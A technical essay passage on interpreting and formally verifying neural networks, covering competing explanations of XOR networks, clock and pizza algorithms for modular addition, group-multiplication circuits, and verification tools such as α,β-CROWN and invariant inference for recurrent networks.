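One can also give up the search for a single explanation. On the pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. This view played a part in a dispute that Méloux and colleagues describe. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues had warned that an intervention may activate a dormant pathway, one that the network doesn't normally use. The intervention then changes the output as expected, but the explanation misrepresents how the network ordinarily works. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that people can still use explanations found by distributed alignment search to predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues think the dispute is resolved once people say what they want the explanation for.

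Physics has a precedent in the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which treat different quantities as basic but make the same predictions. Physicists use whichever is more convenient. Philosophers still debate whether evidence can, or should, always decide between such theories.

Researchers sometimes have a reason to prefer an explanation that fits less well. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that compares pairs of objects correctly except on one input, where it treats two different objects as the same. An algorithm that includes this exception would fit perfectly. A simpler algorithm without it would fit slightly worse, but only the simpler one lets us say that the network misrepresents the two objects. It may also better predict what the network will do elsewhere. If so, the choice between explanations depends partly on what the explanation is for, however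 much data researchers collect.

The pragmatic view works best when the aim of a logical analysis is to prove something about a network's outputs. Any two exact descriptions of those outputs are equivalent, so a proof can soundly use either one. For example, if the inputs are always 0 or 1, a proof can treat exclusive-or as "x or y, and not both" or as "exactly one of x and y".

Accepting several explanations works less well when someone wants to change the network. The explanations that place Q in three different locations agreed on all 16 interchanges, but they differ on whether the second copy can be deleted. At most one answer can be right, and deleting the copy shows which. Accepting several explanations is therefore reasonable only when they agree about the interventions people intend to make, and a perfect score on a narrower set of interventions doesn't establish that they do.

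## Different networks that solve the same task

Two networks trained on the same task will normally have different weights, because training starts from random weights and usually takes the examples in random order, and the loss has many low points. The weights can differ greatly even if both networks perform perfectly, so a logical description of one network may be false of the other. This problem is separate from the fact that thousands of explanations can fit a single network. How serious it is depends on how the two networks differ.

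### Differences that change nothing

Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change any output. A layer with n units can therefore be arranged in n! orders that all compute the same function. Network A has 2 hidden units, which gives 2 orders, while a layer of 128 units has about 4·10²¹⁵. Training favours no particular order, because if two units had been swapped at the start, gradient descent would have taken the same steps with those units swapped. The order therefore depends only on the random starting weights.

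Rescaling h₂ left network A's output unchanged. The same rescaling works for any ReLU unit and any positive factor c, because ReLU(c·z) equals c·ReLU(z). Since c can be different for every unit, each solution belongs to an infinite family of weight settings that compute the same function.

Training can favour some members of this family. Many training procedures use weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights. A unit with one incoming weight of 4 and one outgoing weight of 1 adds 16 + 1 = 17 to that sum. Halving the first weight and doubling the second makes both 2 and reduces the total to 8, so weight decay pushes the unit towards the version with equal weights.

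A logical description should not depend on the order or the scale of the units. This rules out statements about "the second hidden unit", which depend on the order, and "some hidden unit outputs exactly 1 at (1, 1)", which depends on the scale. It still allows "some hidden unit is positive at (1, 1) and in no other row of the truth table".

### Network B

No amount of reordering and rescaling turns network A into network B, which also computes exclusive-or with two hidden units:

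g₁ = ReLU(x − y)
g₂ = ReLU(y − x)
output = g₁ + g₂

| x | y | g₁ | g₂ | output of B | output of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

On the first four rows, g₁ computes "x and not y" and g₂ computes "y and not x", so the formula that misdescribed the inside of network A is correct for network B. Interchange interventions ruled out these two statements for network A, whose hidden layer merges (0, 1) and (1, 0). Network B's hidden layer keeps those two rows apart but merges (0, 0) with (1, 1), so no later part of network B could compute "x and y".

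The last row shows that the two networks also compute different functions. Network B outputs |x − y|, so its formula in Łukasiewicz logic is ¬(x ↔ y). This is equivalent to network A's formula, (x ⊕ y) ⊙ ¬(x ⊙ y), in classical logic but not in Łukasiewicz logic. For inputs between 0 and 1, the gap between the two outputs is twice the distance from the point (x, y) to the nearest edge of the unit square. The outputs are therefore equal only when at least one input is 0 or 1.

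If all the training examples come from the truth table, both networks fit them perfectly and the data give no reason to prefer either. Some statements are nevertheless true of both:

| Statement | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| The output at (1, 0) is 1 | true | true |
| The output at (½, ½) is 1 | true | false |
| Some hidden unit computes "x and y" | true | false |
| Some hidden unit computes "x and not y" | false | true |
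| There are at least two hidden units | true | true |

The last statement is a shared invariant of all networks that compute exclusive-or with a single hidden layer of ReLU units. With only one hidden unit, the output could only rise, or only fall, as the sum entering that unit increased. Testing whether the output is at least ½ would then be equivalent to using a single threshold unit, which cannot compute exclusive-or.

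### Clocks and pizzas

Networks A and B have hand-picked weights, so they show that different solutions exist but not that training finds them. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on modular addition, which is adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number, in this case 59. A 12-hour clock does the same with 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

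Some of the trained networks arranged the numbers around circles. On a clock face with 0 at an angle of 0°, the number t lies at an angle of 30t°, at the point (cos 30t°, sin 30t°). There are at least two ways to add numbers using such points.

The clock algorithm adds the angles. The number 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°, which add up to 390°, the same direction as 30°, where 1 lies. The network has the coordinates rather than the angles, so it uses the rule cos(α + β) = cos α·cos β − sin α·sin β and a similar one for the sine. These rules require multiplying one input by the other. Neel Nanda and colleagues had earlier found this algorithm in a trained transformer.

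The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two points. For 10 and 3, the points are (0.5, −0.87) and (0, 1), and their midpoint is (0.25, 0.07), which lies at 15°. Doubling this angle gives 30° and the answer 1. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on the same line through the centre, like the line down the middle of two opposite pizza slices. The network can double the angle without multiplying inputs, because cos 2t is roughly |cos t| − |sin t|, and two ReLU units can compute an absolute value, as they do in network B.

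The pizza algorithm has trouble adding numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. With 59 numbers on the circle, no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite ones have a midpoint so close to the centre that errors are likely. The network compensates by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that pairs far apart on one circle are closer on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one of the six circles in a pizza network, its accuracy fell from 100% to 32.8%.

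The two algorithms also leave different traces in the output. For a candidate answer c, the clock algorithm gives the score

cos(w(a + b − c)),

where w is the angle between neighbouring numbers on the circle. The pizza algorithm multiplies this by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, so its confidence depends on how far apart a and b are. In one pizza network, after Zhong and colleagues had isolated single circles, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores and the clock formula for about 75%. Another difference is that a small change to either input's point has the same effect in the pizza algorithm, because only the midpoint matters. On a scale where 100% means that the effects are identical, the pizza network reached 99.37% and a clock network 33.36%.

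The algorithm a transformer learned depended on its attention, the part that can multiply inputs. Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention from 0 (fixed in advance) to 1 (normal). Most networks learned the pizza algorithm at low strengths and the clock algorithm at high ones, with a fairly sharp change between them. In wider networks, the change came at a higher strength. Every network in this comparison had perfect accuracy on sums outside its training data, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

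The full results are less clear-cut than this contrast. Only about 34% of the one-layer transformers met the criterion for using circles, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Other networks arranged the numbers along a line or a curve in three dimensions, and Zhong and colleagues did not explain most of these.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clocks and pizzas are versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. In the exact theorem, the remainders on division by 3 and by 4 determine any number from 0 to 11. If the first remainder is 1, the number is 1, 4, 7 or 10. If the second is 3, the number is 3, 7 or 11. Only 7 is in both lists. Since 59 is prime, it has no smaller factors to use in this way, but units can respond to numbers that are roughly evenly spaced. In one group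 of units from a pizza network, the strong responses were about 59/15 = 3.93 apart, so a unit that responded strongly to a number also responded strongly to the numbers 4 above and 4 below it. Several groups with different spacings can together narrow down the answer. The paper finds this pattern in a clock network too.

The similarity is real, but the more abstract description omits some of what the networks do. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle, the pizza network's accuracy fell to zero at certain differences between the two numbers, while the clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. Predicting those errors requires knowing which algorithm the network uses.

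### Rival readings of group multiplication

Modular addition is a group, a set of operations in which any two combine into a third and each has an inverse that undoes it. Another group is S₅, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, where the order of the operations matters. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks to predict the product ab of two group members a and b, meaning "do b, then a".

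Their explanation uses a mathematical sense of "representation", which has nothing to do with patterns of activity. A representation of a group assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each member a, so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the members. They propose that the network works in three steps:

1. Convert a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply these to get ρ(ab).
3. For each candidate c, multiply the result by the matrix of c's inverse and add up the numbers on the diagonal. This sum is as large as it can be when c = ab.

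For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the sum is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the clock algorithm's score. For S₅, the simplest useful representation is the sign, which is 1 if a rearrangement takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. The sign alone rules out only half of the 120 candidates. The "standard" representation uses 4-by-4 matrices, and its score is the number of objects that c and ab send to the same place, minus 1. The right answer matches ab on all five objects and scores 4, while a wrong answer matches on at most three and scores at most 2.

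In the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, which had 128 hidden units, these two scores accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the output. Replacing the output with an approximation built from the two scores reduced the loss on new examples by 70%, so the remaining variation was apparently noise. When they removed the part of the hidden activity that carried the standard matrix of ab, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than the loss of about 4.8 from random guessing.

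Chughtai and colleagues then trained networks on seven groups, with two architectures and four random seeds for each. All the networks seemed to use the three-step algorithm, but with different representations. Of 50 networks trained on S₅ with different seeds, most used two representations, typically the sign and the standard one, while others used more or different ones. The researchers concluded that the results support "weak universality", in which networks use circuits from the same family, but not "strong universality", in which they all use the same circuits.

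Dashiell Stander and colleagues (2024) used cosets to interpret networks trained on the same task. For S₅, a typical coset is the set of 24 rearrangements that send object 2 to place 4. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) links each hidden unit to such a set. If the product ab belongs to the set, the contributions of a and b cancel and the unit is off. If the unit is on, it raises the scores of candidates outside the set relative to those inside. An active unit linked to this example set therefore supports the conclusion that the product does not send object 2 to place 4, much as Belfiore and colleagues' logical cells exclude conditions.

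Wu and colleagues argue that both accounts are incomplete. The first leaves open how ReLU units multiply matrices. The second is compatible with many settings of the weights, some of which would perform badly. Their own formula combines the two, and for the standard representation it comes down to a simple procedure. The network has a number for each of the five places. To score a candidate c, follow each object to two places:

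- the place where b sends it
- the place it reaches if one applies c and then undoes a

For each object, c loses ReLU(number of the second place − number of the first place) points. If c = ab, the two places are the same for every object, so c loses nothing. Suppose instead that the places are numbered 1 to 5 and c is wrong only in swapping the objects that belong in places 2 and 5. The differences are 3 and −3, the ReLU keeps only the 3, and c loses 3 points. Every wrong candidate loses something, because the places have different numbers and rearranging objects among them always moves at least one object to a higher number.

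The formula needs one unit for each combination of an object and a place, or 25 units. It also explains why networks learn a second representation of S₅ much less often than the standard one, although both have matrices of the same size. This difference had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. By Wu and colleagues' formula, the second representation needs at least 100 units. The random seed still affects which representations a network learns, but their frequencies are partly predictable.

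To test the explanations, Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅ and used each explanation to derive a guaranteed minimum accuracy for each network. Trying all 14,400 pairs of inputs took 2.20 seconds on average and showed that the networks were essentially perfect. Computing the minimum from the new explanation took 0.75 seconds, and the result was nearly 100% for about half of the networks but 0% for most of the others. The coset explanation gave a minimum of 0% for every network. Wu and colleagues do not treat a minimum of 0% as strong evidence against an explanation, because a true explanation may be hard to turn into a proof.

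Many of the failures had a visible cause. In some networks, the numbers for the places differed between units. These networks had a higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had stopped at a poorer solution. In others, some combinations were missing. All 100 networks had the weight patterns that the two earlier papers described, but these patterns were not enough to prove that any of the networks worked. The description that could prove it was true of only about half of them.

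### Recurrent networks

The stable states of recurrent networks can also differ between solutions. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained thousands of networks with several common designs on tasks from neuroscience, such as remembering the most recent of a series of on-off signals. The geometry of the activity varied greatly between designs, but the number and arrangement of the stable states, and the transitions between them, often looked the same.

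Networks trained on the same task agree partly because the task requires it. If a network has to remember three independent yes-or-no signals for as long as necessary, its activity needs eight separate regions in which to stay, one for each combination. With fewer, two combinations would eventually lead to the same activity, and no later layer could tell them apart. But these regions don't have to be stable states, because a cycle could also store a combination. The network could have additional stable states that the task never uses. When trained networks agree on these optional features, we can learn something about training from it.

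The five-state machine that Oliva and Lago-Fernández extracted is a similar case. Two strings must leave a network in different states if some continuation makes one acceptable and the other not. For Tomita 3, this rule divides all strings into five classes, so every network that recognises the language without error must have at least five distinct kinds of state. Another network might have twelve clusters instead of eight, but merging them in the same way would again give the five-state machine.

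More recent work measures how much solutions vary, which neuroscientists call solution degeneracy. Huang and colleagues (2025) compared 3,400 networks on four tasks in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*. Harder tasks made the networks' dynamics more similar but their weights more different. A harder task seems to leave fewer ways to organise the activity, but many sets of weights that can produce it. Larger networks were more alike in both dynamics and weights. This is compatible with Méloux and colleagues' finding that wider networks have more explanations, because they counted the explanations that fit each network and did not compare networks with each other.

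### Comparing networks without interpreting them

Researchers usually have to explain two networks before they can say whether both work in the same way. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a test that skips this step. They start from the principle that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. An interpretation here is a simplified causal model of the network at a chosen level of detail. The test does not need to know what the interpretation is:

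1. In each network, find parts that make no difference to its performance on the task.
2. Create variants of each network by changing only those parts. All the variants count as implementations of the original network's interpretation.
3. Measure the distance between two variants by how well a linear map can turn the activations of one into those of the other, in whichever direction it works worse.
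4. Take two variants of the first network and one of the second. Score 1 if the first two are at least as close to each other as the first is to the third, and 0 otherwise. Then do the same with the networks' roles exchanged, and add the two scores.
5. Repeat this n times. If s is the total score, the result, called congruity, is 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If each variant is always closer to a variant of its own network, s/n is 2 and the congruity is 0. If this happens only half the time, s/n is 1 and the congruity is 1, because the activations then can't be used to tell which network a variant comes from.

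Sun and Toneva first tried the test on a task where they knew the answers. Networks had to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures for this and produced 100 networks for each. Four of the procedures sort the list first, and the other two look for duplicates in other ways. Congruity was high between networks with the same procedure. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting procedures and 0.01 between these and the other two, so it also reflected how similar the procedures were.

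They then tested two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on a task where the model must choose which of two names completes a sentence. Earlier studies had found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and another in the Pythia models. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to particular GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva could only guess at the reason. The results are promising for anyone who hopes to apply an interpretation of a small model to a large one. But models in the same family share an architecture and much of their training, so this experiment does not show that the test would detect a shared algorithm in two models that are otherwise very different.

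### What the equivalence test guarantees

Sun and Toneva also prove two inequalities about interpretive equivalence. Let D be the distance between two interpretations, defined as the furthest that any implementation of one can be from the nearest implementation of the other. Let R be the distance between the two networks' activations, and let K₁ and K₂ be the largest distances between two implementations of the same interpretation. Then

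D ≤ K₁ + K₂ + R + e
D ≥ (R − e′)/(L + 1),

where e and e′ collect various approximation errors and L limits how strongly a change in a circuit can affect the activations used for the comparison.

The second inequality implies that two networks with very different activations have different interpretations. For example, if R = 5, e′ = 1 and L = 1, then D is at least 2. The first inequality is often less informative. If K₁ and K₂ are both 1, it cannot show that D is below 2, even for two networks with identical activations. An interpretation that covers a wide variety of networks has a large K, so the guarantee is weakest for general interpretations, which are the ones we would most like to share between networks. The inequalities also assume that the activations are close to linear functions of the output, and that the output is close to a linear function of the activations.

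The result also depends on the level of detail. Sun and Toneva prove that if any level is allowed, two networks that compute the same function on the task always have equivalent interpretations. They do this by describing each network as a single step from input to output. On the truth table, this would make networks A and B equivalent. In practice, the researcher sets the level by deciding which parts of a network can change without affecting its interpretation. Even if two networks pass the test, someone still has to interpret one of them.

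### Weights, functions and shared properties

A logical description can be about one network's weights, the function it computes, or what all solutions have in common. A description of the weights is enough for checking a single network before using it, regardless of what another random seed would have produced. A description of the function applies to every network with the same outputs, but it has to specify the inputs. For example, networks A and B share the formula "exactly one of x and y" on the truth table but not on fractions. A description of the function also doesn't determine what the hidden units do.

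The features that all solutions share can often be worked out from the task alone, which may make them a less useful subject for a general theory than they seem. For example, the two hidden units for exclusive-or and the five states for Tomita 3 follow from the task. The S₅ task does not require any matrices, because a network with 14,400 hidden units could use each one to recognise a single pair of inputs and look up the answer. The patterns found in group networks are therefore facts about the solutions that training reaches under certain conditions, and they might not appear under others.

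Most of the evidence that networks converge on the same solution comes from coarse descriptions, such as the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem or the arrangement of stable states. Most of the evidence that their solutions vary comes from finer descriptions, such as whether a network uses the clock or the pizza algorithm, or which representations it uses. The same networks can be alike under a coarse description and differ under a finer one. But the coarsest description, "it gives the right answer", fits every network that solves the task and doesn't explain how any of them does it. Convergence is therefore informative only if the shared description excludes some networks that would also solve the task.

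The three-step algorithm for groups passes this test because it excludes the lookup table. Chughtai and colleagues found that their networks first memorised the training examples and only later relied on the general algorithm. For modular addition, the networks that do not arrange numbers in circles would be a good test of any claim to universality. The evidence of convergence so far comes mainly from small networks on tasks with a known mathematical structure. It is unclear whether it would extend to ordinary language, where nobody has a list of the possible algorithms.

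In *Math for AI Safety*, an invitation to mathematicians to work in the field, Levine (2026) asks which algorithm training selects from the many that fit the training data. Levine adds that two systems can behave the same way even though one is easier to understand, and suggests designing training methods that lead to that one. Oliva and Lago-Fernández's use of noise and Zhong and colleagues' changes to attention suggest that researchers can influence the kind of solution training reaches, at least on a small scale.

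## Finding invariants and proving them

Hoare could find his invariant by weakening a goal he had already written down. Someone analysing a trained network has to find a useful invariant without such a goal to start from, then prove that it holds on every relevant input. Network A is small enough to show what makes this difficult.

Suppose x and y each range from 0 to 1. The simplest way to bound the output h₁ − 2·h₂ is to bound each unit separately. The sum x + y lies between 0 and 2, so h₁ lies between 0 and 2, and h₂ lies between 0 and 1. Combining the extremes gives a lower bound of 0 − 2·1 = −2 and an upper bound of 2 − 2·0 = 2. These bounds are correct but much too wide, because no input makes h₁ equal to 0 and h₂ equal to 1 at the same time.

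A relation between the two units rules out such combinations:

h₂ = max(0, h₁ − 1)

The invariant holds for every input because both units receive the sum x + y and differ only in their bias. If h₁ is at most 1, then h₂ is 0 and the output equals h₁. If h₁ lies between 1 and 2, the output is h₁ − 2(h₁ − 1) = 2 − h₁. In both cases the output lies between 0 and 1.

This relation follows from the weights, but no part of the network records it or marks it as useful. It is easy to find here because the network has only one pair of hidden units. A network with 300 hidden units has 44,850 pairs, and the useful relation might involve many units or hold for only some inputs.

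### How a verification tool relates units

A verification tool starts from a property that a person has stated, such as "if both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the output is at most 1". It then tries either to find a counterexample, such as inputs in that range that give an output above 1, or to prove that none exists.

Nobody has to tell the tool how h₁ and h₂ are related. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, include a description of the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, which bounds units with linear expressions instead of fixed numbers. For network A, write s for x + y, so that h₁ = s. The graph of h₂ has a kink, but for s between 0 and 2 it lies between two straight lines:

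½(s − 1) ≤ h₂ ≤ ½s

The output is s − 2·h₂, so it is at least s − s = 0 and at most s − (s − 1) = 1, which is the exact range. The method succeeds because s appears in the bounds for both units, so the tool doesn't combine a small h₁ with a large h₂.

The slope of the lower line is a choice, and a poor choice loosens the bound without making it wrong. For example, the flat line h₂ ≥ 0 is also valid, but it only shows that the output is at most 2. α,β-CROWN uses gradient ascent to find better slopes.

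If the lines give bounds that are too loose to prove the property, the tool splits the problem into cases, such as "h₂ is on" and "h₂ is off", and bounds each case separately. This technique is called branch and bound. Once every ReLU unit is fixed as on or off, the network is linear, and linear programming can determine whether the property holds. But n undecided units can produce up to 2ⁿ cases, so the tool needs good bounds to rule out most of them early.

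### Activation patterns

These methods find the relations needed for a property that someone has already stated. Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) looked for the properties themselves in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (also published as *Finding Invariants in Deep Neural Networks*). Their candidates are activation patterns, which list units that must be on and units that must be off. For network A with inputs between 0 and 1, the pattern "h₁ on, h₂ off" covers the inputs where 0 < x + y ≤ 1, and the output for those inputs is x + y.

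Their faster method works on one layer at a time:

1. Run the network on many inputs. For each, record which units in the layer are on and what answer the network gives.
2. Train a decision tree to predict the answer from these records. Each path through the tree gives a pattern, such as "units 3 and 17 on, unit 20 off".
3. Keep the patterns that always led to the same answer in the data.
4. Ask a solver to prove that every possible input with this pattern gets that answer. If the solver finds a counterexample, add more units to the pattern and try again.

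The last step turns a regularity in the data into an invariant. Gopinath and colleagues tried the method on a network from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The network receives the positions and speeds of two aircraft and either reports no conflict or recommends one of four turns. It has six hidden layers of 50 units. In the fifth layer, the researchers found a pattern for "no conflict" that covered 109,417 of their 384,221 recorded inputs, and the solver proved a stricter version of it within five minutes.

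Such a pattern can also split a difficult proof in two. The first part proves that the inputs of interest lead to the pattern, and the second proves that the pattern leads to the desired answer. For one safety property, the solver took about 31 minutes without the pattern and 7 minutes with it. For another, the solver had run for 12 hours without finding an answer. The researchers then split the problem into two groups of parallel checks. The first group took an hour, and the slowest check in the second took 2 hours and 10 minutes. Because the checks ran in parallel, it is hard to tell how much total computation the split saved.

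The proofs became shorter, but the invariants were not necessarily easy to understand. To complete the 7-minute proof, Gopinath and colleagues had to fix 48 of the layer's 50 units, so the invariant was closer to a full record of the layer's state than to a concept. They obtained more readable statements by translating patterns back into limits on the inputs. One was that, for a certain distance and certain angles between the aircraft, the network answered "no conflict" whatever their speeds. Experts on the system confirmed that this was valid and new to them.

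### Inductive invariants for recurrent networks

An activation pattern describes a single pass through a feedforward network. In a recurrent network, activity from one step affects the next, so a proof about long inputs needs an invariant in Hoare's sense. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, automated the search for one. Their simplest example has a single memory m, which starts at 0. At each step, the network receives a number x between −3 and 3, computes

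h = ReLU(m + x),

outputs h and stores it as the new m. The claim to prove is that the output stays below 16 for five steps.

One could copy the network five times and treat the result as one large feedforward network. This is called unrolling, and it becomes expensive for long inputs. Jacoby and colleagues instead guess a bound that grows steadily with the step number t:

m ≤ α·(t − 1)

The program has to find a suitable α:

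- With α = 2, consecution fails. At step 1 the memory is 0, so an input of 3 makes it 3 at step 2, which is above the limit of 2.
- With α = 4, the bound is an invariant but too weak. It allows a memory of 16 at step 5, so it can't exclude an output of 19.
- With α = 3, the bound is an invariant because adding at most 3 to 3(t − 1) gives at most 3t. At step 5 the memory is at most 12, so the output is at most 15.

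The program searches for α by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. If the bound fails consecution, α must be larger, and if the bound is too weak, α must be smaller. Each check covers only one step, so the program can pass it to Marabou, a solver for feedforward networks.

When a layer has several memory units, loosening the bound on one can invalidate the proof of the bound on another, so the program looks for all the layer's bounds together. Even a true property may have no proof of this kind if proving it requires a more complicated invariant than a separate straight-line bound on each memory unit.

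Jacoby and colleagues tested the method on six networks that recognise speakers by voice, each with about 220 units. They asked whether changing each input number by at most 0.01 could make the second-ranked speaker rank first. The program proved this impossible in 1,919 of 2,850 cases (67%), with a median time of 5.39 seconds. The other cases were inconclusive. Each network had 20 speakers to choose from, but the proofs rule out only a switch to the second-ranked one. The original inputs were also vectors held constant over time instead of real recordings.

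On a smaller network and an input of 180 steps, the new method took 2.5 seconds, while a tool based on unrolling had not finished after 24 hours. However, the new method could generally prove fewer properties for longer inputs, because its bounds keep growing with time while the network's actual activity usually doesn't grow much.

This technique could supply the missing proof that covers every point in each cluster that Oliva and Lago-Fernández found in recurrent networks. It would need invariants that describe several separate regions, because a single interval for each unit would merge the clusters.

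### What current tools can handle

The 2026 competition ranked 13 tools on up to 3,618 problems involving 553 networks. The 2025 competition ranked seven tools (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The largest network in both years was the same image classifier, with 138 million parameters. Most of the others had far fewer, and the ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000.

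The number of parameters only roughly predicts how hard a network is to verify. Some of the problems for the largest network allow only a single pixel to change, so many units stay fixed. The two image transformers in the competition had fewer than 80,000 parameters each. To make them verifiable, their designers used only two or three layers and replaced one of the usual operations with a simpler one. The transformers classified about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

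For success rates, the best figures come from a set of image classifiers that Konstantin Kaulen prepared for the competition. They were the product of certified training, which aims to produce networks whose robustness a tool can prove. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The tool had to prove that no small change to the pixels would alter a correct answer. A limit of 2/255 means that each colour value can change by two steps on a scale of 255. Four of the six networks gave these results:

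| Images and permitted change | Network | Correct answers | Correct and proved robust | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

Across all six networks, the tool left 2,994 of 60,000 cases undecided, or about 5%. This is a good result for networks trained to be easy to verify, but such training lowers accuracy. Of the standard-width CIFAR-10 networks, the one trained for the larger permitted change gave about 26 percentage points fewer correct answers than the one trained for the smaller change. The wide network in the second row gave slightly more correct answers than the one above it, but the tool proved fewer of them robust. The tool also left more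 cases undecided for the wide network, enough to account for the whole difference, so that network may be just as robust.

### Checking the verifier

Verification tools may have bugs. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. Some of its problems have counterexamples that the organisers know but standard search methods tend to miss, so a tool that reports a proof for one of these problems must be wrong. One participating tool, SobolBox, sometimes reports that a property holds after sampling many inputs, although its author acknowledges that this isn't a proof.

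A team at Stony Brook University built vibecheck, the tool in second place, in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. The ranking suggests that the tool works well, but users have less reason to trust a proof if nobody has carefully checked the code that produced it.

A solver can avoid the need for such trust by recording a proof that a simpler program can check. Suppose someone doubts that network A's output stays below 1.1 for inputs between 0 and 1. The record needs only two cases:

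- If h₂ is off, x + y is at most 1 and the output equals x + y. An output of at least 1.1 would require x + y ≥ 1.1. Subtracting the first inequality gives 0 ≥ 0.1.
- If h₂ is on, x + y is at least 1 and the output equals 2 − (x + y). An output of at least 1.1 would require x + y ≤ 0.9. Comparing the two inequalities again gives 0 ≥ 0.1.

The checker only has to confirm that the cases cover everything and that the arithmetic is right. If a system of linear inequalities has no solution, some combination of them always produces a contradiction, so the solver can record that combination for every case it closes. These proofs can be long, since a search with a million cases may need a million records.

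Even a perfect proof may concern a slightly different network from the one that runs, because many tools reason about exact real numbers, whereas computers round. The organisers therefore tightened the rules on counterexamples in 2026. Previously, a counterexample could count as correct even if it slightly broke the stated limits, so one tool could prove a property while another got credit for refuting it. Now the input must meet the limits exactly. A tool still receives full points if rounding puts the output on the wrong side of a limit by at most 0.0001, but such a result no longer counts against a tool that reports a proof.

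### What NP-completeness implies

As Jacoby and colleagues note, verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete even when the conditions on the inputs and outputs are linear. The reason is that a network can encode a logical puzzle. In a formula such as "(x or not y or z) and …", each bracket is a clause, and the puzzle is to find truth values that make every clause true. One can turn it into a network as follows:

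1. For each clause, add a unit that detects when the clause is false. For "x or not y or z", this can be ReLU(y − x − z), which is 1 when x = 0, y = 1 and z = 0, and 0 for the other seven combinations.
2. Let the first output be 1 minus the sum of these units. It reaches 1 only if all the clauses are true.
3. Let the second output be the sum of x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all the variables. If every variable lies between 0 and 1, this sum is 0 only when each one is exactly 0 or 1.

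The first output can be 1 while the second is 0 if and only if the puzzle has a solution. A tool that could quickly verify every ReLU network could therefore quickly solve all such puzzles, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. One of the competition's benchmarks consists of networks built in a similar way from random formulas with up to 100 variables.

The theorem concerns how computing time grows over an unlimited family of networks, which may include some designed to be difficult. It therefore can't be used to predict whether a particular trained network will be hard or easy to verify. The results for certified training suggest that training can favour networks that are easier to verify.

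Two networks that compute the same function can also differ greatly in how hard they are to verify, because their weights differ. The Relusplitter benchmark, by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, uses networks that a program has rewritten to be harder to verify without changing what they compute. For example, if a unit's sum z is always positive, the unit outputs z and the tool never has to split it into cases. One could replace it with c + ReLU(z − c) − ReLU(c − z), which also equals z. If c lies within the range of z, each new unit is on for some inputs and off for others, so the tool may have to consider both cases.

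### Symmetries and circuits are also hard to find

Symmetries, the changes that leave a network's output the same, present a similar problem to the run-time invariants discussed so far. In *The Complexity of Explaining Neural Networks Through (group) Invariants*, Ensign, Neville and colleagues (2017) proved that various questions about the symmetries implicit in a network are NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every NP-complete problem. The result applies to any universal architecture and covers some questions that require only approximate answers. Their key idea is that finding a problem's symmetries would make it possible to solve the problem.

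Deciding whether a network has a given symmetry can be as hard as deciding whether a Boolean formula has a solution. Given a formula φ, one can build a network that outputs 1 exactly when φ is true and an extra input z is 1. If φ has a solution, switching z between 0 and 1 changes the output at that solution. If φ has no solution, the output is always 0, so switching z is a symmetry.

The example is less discouraging when a researcher already has a likely symmetry in mind. For a network trained on images, the researcher might shift images slightly sideways and look for cases where the output changes. Such tests can refute an exact symmetry or show that it holds approximately on the test images, but they cannot prove it for all images or reveal a symmetry that nobody thought to test.

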